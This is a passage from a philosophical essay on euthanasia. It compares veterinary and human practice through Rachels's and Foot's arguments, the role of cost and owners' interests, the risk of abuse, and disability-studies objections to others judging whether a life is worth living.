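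Doctors can sedate a patient so deeply that she feels nothing until she dies. This weakens Rachels's argument, since a lethal injection is no longer kinder to a patient who isn't suffering. It also makes it harder to say what a sedated patient gains by waiting to die. One vet in the German groups asked why she should sedate a dog for two days when she could euthanize it at once. A doctor answered that he doesn't intend the patient's death and can still wake her if he needs to. Being able to wake her is a benefit if she might say goodbye to her family, but it would do little for most dogs.

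### Costs, convenience and abuse

Money affects decisions about animals more openly. In a study that Cooney and Kipperman cite, 57% of American small-animal vets said that at least once a day, owners' lack of money kept them from giving the care they wanted to. If an owner can't pay to mend a dog's broken leg, a vet may believe that death is better for the dog than an untreated fracture. The vet could be right, and killing the dog could be the kindest thing the vet can do. We still wouldn't reason that way about a child with a broken leg, because we think somebody must pay for the operation. When the first premise is applied to the dog, "nobody can relieve it" sometimes means only that nobody is willing to provide or pay for the treatment.

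Many owners refuse to base the decision about euthanasia on money. *In sickness and health*, a study of people who treat their cats for diabetes, quotes a woman who had promised her cat never to end its life because of her finances or tiredness. Owners can also keep an animal alive too long because of their own feelings. Kogan, Currin-McCulloch and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Live Without Him in My Home*, found owners torn between giving compassionate care and holding on to the animal for as long as possible.

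Relatives of human patients have their own interests too, and Foot thinks this is the most serious problem with making euthanasia legal. Many people badly want to be rid of a sick parent or spouse, and might call it mercy when they were acting for themselves. She adds that active euthanasia is easier to abuse than passive, since Hitler could not have killed 275,000 people by waiting for them to need life-saving treatment. Even if doctors killed only patients who asked, old people might come to feel that they ought to ask. She therefore hesitates to support a general change in the law, although she thinks some individual acts would be permissible.

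Veterinary practice gives some support to these fears. In one study, 42% of vets said they had at least once used euthanasia to resolve a difficult case when it may not have been best for the animal. But animals are property and can't complain, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to adults who must request euthanasia themselves. The finding is more worrying for proposals to let families and doctors decide for people who can't speak for themselves.

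### Who judges whether a life is worth living

Writers in disability studies object to how such decisions are made in both human and veterinary medicine. In *Veterinary ethics and companion animal euthanasia*, Arathoon and Van Patter (2024) point out that many disabled people distrust doctors' judgements about their quality of life. Healthy people tend to see a disability as a personal tragedy, and may overlook what disabled people can still do and how far their difficulties come from a lack of support. Arathoon and Van Patter also criticise Singer, saying that his comparisons between the mental abilities of animals and disabled people raise the standing of animals at disabled people's expense.

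The objection is a good one against Rachels's other example. Some parents of newborns with Down's syndrome refused a simple operation to clear a blocked intestine, and the babies slowly died. Rachels thought a quick death would have been less cruel. Foot replies that most children with Down's syndrome can live contentedly, so letting them die isn't euthanasia, because it is done to spare other people trouble. Rachels himself pointed out that the blocked intestine was irrelevant to whether such a child should live. A defender of his argument should give up the example and rely on patients whose suffering is beyond doubt.

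Arathoon and Van Patter apply the same criticism to pets. They cite a UK study of dogs under three in which undesirable behaviour was the most common reason for euthanasia, at 33.7% of cases. Some of these dogs were dangerous, but others may have had anxiety that treatment could have helped. They also cite the writer Sunaura Taylor, who challenges the assumption that it is natural for a disabled animal to die by collecting examples of disabled animals that adapt and survive. A dog that can't walk may still enjoy its life if somebody helps it. Owners who put it down out of pity may misjudge what is good for it, just as a stranger who pities a man in a wheelchair may misjudge what is good for him.

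These arguments leave open the possibility that death is sometimes better for a patient or an animal. They count most heavily against letting other people decide, and least against a competent patient's request to die, since she is judging her own life. Even then, her reasons may depend on how others treat her. If a paralysed woman wants to die because she can't get a carer and would have to live in an institution, her request may be sincere and well considered, but finding her a carer would be kinder than killing her.
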